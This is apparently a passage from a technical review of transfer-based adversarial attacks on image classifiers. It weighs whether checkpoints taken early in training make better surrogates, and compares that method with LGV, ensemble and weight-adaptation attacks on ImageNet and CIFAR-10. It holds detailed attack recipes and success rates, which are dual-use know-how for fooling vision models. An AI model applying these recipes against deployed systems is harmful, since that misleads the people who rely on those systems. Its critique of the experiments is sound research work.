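The formula for the weights also sums over all $N$ checkpoints, including those that fail the accuracy threshold. If a discarded first-epoch checkpoint had a gap of zero, it would get 87.6% of the weight. The other three would share the remaining 12.4%, so their total could never reach 98% and the cutoff would have no effect. The weights make sense only if the attacker recomputes them after discarding the inaccurate checkpoints.

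The method uses the weights only to select checkpoints, then averages the selected gradients equally. However, the gradients differ in size, because with the usual cross-entropy loss the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the correct class. If one checkpoint gives that class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.999, the first has an error signal 100 times as large at the start of the attack. Less confident checkpoints, which tend to be earlier ones, therefore dominate the first steps. The imbalance shrinks once the image fools both checkpoints.

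### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues trained their surrogates with SGD for 100 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. They attacked with ten steps of I-FGSM at 16/255. Their comparisons include a plain ensemble attack and AdaEA, which adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack. Both use four fully trained networks, namely ResNet-18, Inception-v3, and the small transformers ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny.

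Li and colleagues also compared their method with LGV, which continues training a finished network at a high learning rate and collects copies along the way. The original LGV attacks one randomly chosen copy per step. They changed it to average 40 copies at every step, which raised its ImageNet success rate by 3.3 points and made the comparison fairer. The table shows average success rates on ImageNet against four convolutional and four transformer targets.

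| Attack | Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | four finished networks | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| AdaEA | four finished networks | 52.1% | 38.4% |
| LGV | ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints | ViT-Tiny | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| LGV | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 71.8% | 28.8% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 91.1% | 61.8% |

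Checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 work very well against convolutional targets, but they do worse against transformers than the four finished networks, two of which are transformers. Adding checkpoints from a ViT-Tiny nearly doubled the success rate against transformers without lowering it against convolutional networks. This requires a second training run. The choice of architectures evidently matters more for transformer targets than the choice of epochs.

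The ViT-Tiny results are also among the few that test whether a transformer's intermediate checkpoints make good surrogates. The checkpoints beat LGV copies of the same architecture on transformer targets by 45.9% to 28.6%. Li and colleagues don't compare them with the finished ViT-Tiny alone, so it remains unclear whether a single transformer becomes a better surrogate partway through training.

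Stronger attacks still helped. With the ResNet-18 checkpoints, MI-FGSM raised the average to 95.2% on convolutional targets and 53.2% on transformers, and adding random resizing raised it to 97.4% and 61.0%. On transformers, changing the attack therefore works almost as well as training a ViT-Tiny.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made from the checkpoints of one ResNet-18 fooled four convolutional targets 99.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks, 92.9% for AdaEA and 62.3% for LGV. Against ensembles of three ResNet-20s, some of which were trained to resist transfer, the checkpoints averaged 90.3%, which was 3.6 points higher than LGV and about five points higher than the plain ensemble and AdaEA.

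Several CIFAR-10 experiments relax the assumption that the attacker has the target's training data. A surrogate trained on 5,000 images, with the target trained on the other 45,000, still reached 98.4%. A surrogate trained on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes, reached 98.2%. The gap rule may be useful here because a network overfits a small dataset much sooner, so an epoch number taken from a full-size run could be too late. On ImageNet, halving the training set to 600,000 images only lowered the average over all eight targets from 61.2% to 58.9%.

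Very small surrogates, a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-10 on ImageNet, performed worse than the ResNet-18, but 14-layer versions came close to it.

Li and colleagues also varied the training recipe on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 99.7% with SGD and step decay from a starting rate of 0.01, 99.8% with SGD and cosine decay, and 98.3% with Adam and step decay from 0.001. The cosine and Adam runs add to the limited evidence from earlier studies, but they don't establish that transferability peaks during such runs, because each figure is for a set of checkpoints and the paper gives none for the finished network trained the same way. At 16/255, nearly every attack on CIFAR-10 works, so a weak or absent peak could go unnoticed.

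### Earliness or the number of models

The attack differs from an ordinary one in two ways: it uses earlier checkpoints, and it uses about 40 of them. Separating the two effects would require comparing a single early checkpoint, the finished network, a set of early checkpoints and an equally large set of late ones, all from the same run. Li and colleagues report none of the single-checkpoint results in their tables, but the other comparisons help narrow down what each change contributes.

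The equal-size control on CIFAR-10 comes closest to holding the number of models fixed. Li and colleagues expanded the plain ensemble from four finished models to 40 by training ten networks for each of its four architectures. Its average attack success rate rose from 91.7% to 98.2%, compared with 99.9% for 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18. The larger ensemble therefore closed 6.5 points of the original 8.2-point gap. AdaEA barely benefited from the additional models and stayed at 93.1%.

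The remaining 1.7 points favour the checkpoints, but they are hard to interpret. The 40 finished models come from four architectures and 40 separate runs, so the two sets differ in more than how long they were trained. Adversarial examples from Gubri and colleagues' single early-stopped ResNet-50 fooled nine CIFAR-10 targets between 87.5% and 99.6% of the time at 8/255, half the limit used here. One early checkpoint might therefore come close to 99.9% on its own at 16/255, leaving no room to show a benefit from the other 39. Repeating the control at 4/255 would be much more informative.

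The control is also worth repeating because its four success rates (98.1%, 98.8%, 97.8% and 97.9%) nearly match those in another table for the surrogate trained on CINIC-10 images (98.2%, 98.8%, 97.8% and 97.9%). This may be a coincidence, since results this close to 100% fall in a narrow range, but the comparison with 40 finished models depends on the control's single row of results.

An ImageNet experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence about timing because all the checkpoints come from the same ResNet-18 run. They replaced their checkpoint selection rule with random draws from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution.

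| Selection | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | All eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Gaussian | 68.5% | 20.2% | 44.4% |
| Random, uniform | 80.8% | 27.8% | 54.3% |
| Accuracy gap | 89.1% | 33.3% | 61.2% |

The paper's text gives the Gaussian baseline an average of 48.9%, but the per-target results in its table average 44.4%, so the gap rule's advantage over this baseline is either 12.3 or 16.8 points. The rule beats the uniform baseline, which has no such discrepancy, by 7 points. The paper doesn't report how many checkpoints the random selections contained or where the Gaussian was centred, so the uniform comparison is safer.

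Uniform selection beats the plain ensemble of four finished networks by 28 points on convolutional targets. Much of the method's main reported advantage on ImageNet must therefore come from something other than careful selection, such as the number of models, the choice of a ResNet-18, or the inclusion of some early checkpoints.

The strongest evidence that checkpoint quality matters as well as quantity comes from Li and colleagues, who added checkpoints to an ensemble in order of weight and measured the average success rate. The rate rose as they added low-gap checkpoints and fell when they added the 40 with the largest gaps, which were the most overfitted. Four of the eight targets in this test were the same convolutional networks they used in their main ImageNet results. If they chose the 98% cut by looking at this curve, those results are slightly biased in favour of their method. Gubri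 and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate validation models.

### How different are checkpoints from one run?

Averaging over many surrogates helps by cancelling what is peculiar to each of them. Suppose that each checkpoint's gradient is a part shared with the target plus a part of its own, and that the checkpoints' own parts have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$ with one another. The variance left after averaging $n$ of them is

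$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Combining 40 unrelated models leaves 2.5% of the variance. If the models' own parts have a correlation of 0.5, 40 models leave 51%, which is worse than the 25% left by four unrelated models. At a correlation of 0.9, 40 models leave 90%, hardly better than a single model.

Neighbouring checkpoints are probably strongly correlated. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that the weights change so little from one epoch to the next that the networks should have similar decision boundaries, and reports that adversarial examples transfer well between neighbouring epochs of an adversarial training run. Forty consecutive checkpoints may therefore provide far fewer than 40 independent estimates of the gradient.

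The learning rate also affects how much the checkpoints differ. A high rate moves the weights further between epochs, which is why LGV uses one. The accuracy gap usually widens after a learning-rate cut, as the network fits its training images more closely, so the gap rule probably selects many checkpoints from before the first cut at epoch 30. These would be early, only lightly overfitted and unusually varied. Li and colleagues don't list the epochs their rule selected, so it is unclear whether the benefit comes from using early checkpoints or varied ones.

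Gubri and colleagues' results show that variety among the networks can matter a great deal. Their method, LGV, trains a ResNet-50 for extra epochs at a high learning rate and collects networks along the way. Attacking these networks separately, as LGV normally does, reached 53.5% on ImageNet, while attacking a single network with their averaged weights reached 38.7%. LGV collects all its networks after ordinary training ends, so variety doesn't require early checkpoints.

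Combining checkpoints also increases the computation each attack needs. Ten steps with 40 checkpoints take 400 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for a single surrogate. To save memory, Li and colleagues tried drawing four of the selected checkpoints at random for each step, which reduces the count to 40, the same as for the ensemble of four finished networks. The success rate fell from 89.1% to 82.1% on convolutional targets and from 33.3% to 26.8% on transformers. On convolutional targets, this is still far above the ensemble's success rate, and the checkpoints need one training run instead of four.

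A fair comparison would also give the single checkpoint more computation. An attacker who can compute 40 or 400 gradients per image could use them on one early checkpoint, with an attack that averages over randomly transformed copies of the image. None of these studies makes that comparison.

### Adapting a finished surrogate instead

Other recent methods start from a finished network and change its weights, which is useful when the attacker has downloaded the surrogate and cannot get its earlier checkpoints. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li et al. (2025) perturb the weights and internal features of a single surrogate during the attack. They report a gain of 19.1 points over the best earlier method, including ensembles.

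The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares several such methods under the same conditions. MBA fine-tunes one surrogate to obtain a distribution over its weights, then attacks several networks drawn from that distribution. Adversarial weight tuning adjusts the surrogate's weights using the adversarial images themselves. Averaged over the four transformer targets at 16/255, MBA reached 71.0% and adversarial weight tuning 74.5%, compared with 54.4% for a plain ensemble of four finished convolutional networks and 22.8% for MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50. LGV reached 44.6%, which is below the ensemble. The checkpoint method of Li and colleagues isn't in the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues caution that some earlier papers used unfair comparisons, so its results still need an independent test.

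The newest of these methods adapts the surrogate in a handful of steps. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, update the image change $\delta$ and the surrogate's weights $w$ together:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \beta\,\nabla_\delta J_w(x+\delta, y), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,\nabla_w\big[J_w(x+\delta,y) + \tau J_w(x,y)\big].$$

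The attack changes the image to raise the loss and the weights to lower it, while $\tau$ controls how much the network must also preserve its accuracy on the clean image. This amounts to a few steps of adversarial training on the images under attack. In their tests, it smoothed the surrogate's loss within about ten steps. The method then restores the original weights before the next batch so the changes don't accumulate. The faster version uses the adapted weights only to find a good starting point for $\delta$, then runs an ordinary attack on the original surrogate.

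On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 surrogate, an attack that combines momentum and random resizing fooled ten targets 39.5% of the time. The faster version raised this to 46.5%, and the full version, which keeps adapting the weights throughout the attack, to 49.3%. Both versions took more than four times as long per image as the attack without them and used about three times the memory. Most of the gain was on convolutional targets. Against transformers, the success rate rose from 27.6% to 28.1% with the faster version and to 30.7% with the full one.

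The weight updates seem to account for the smaller part of the improvement. Liu and colleagues tested the components separately on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Learning the starting point produced most of the gain against convolutional targets, and adding weight updates made those results slightly worse. Updating the weights helped against the two transformer targets, but by less than two points of segmentation accuracy.

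Liu and colleagues cite undertrained surrogates as a way to flatten the loss but don't include them among their baselines. An early checkpoint may leave their adaptation method less to smooth, or it may be a better starting point. Running the method on an early and a finished checkpoint of the same ResNet-50 would distinguish these possibilities.
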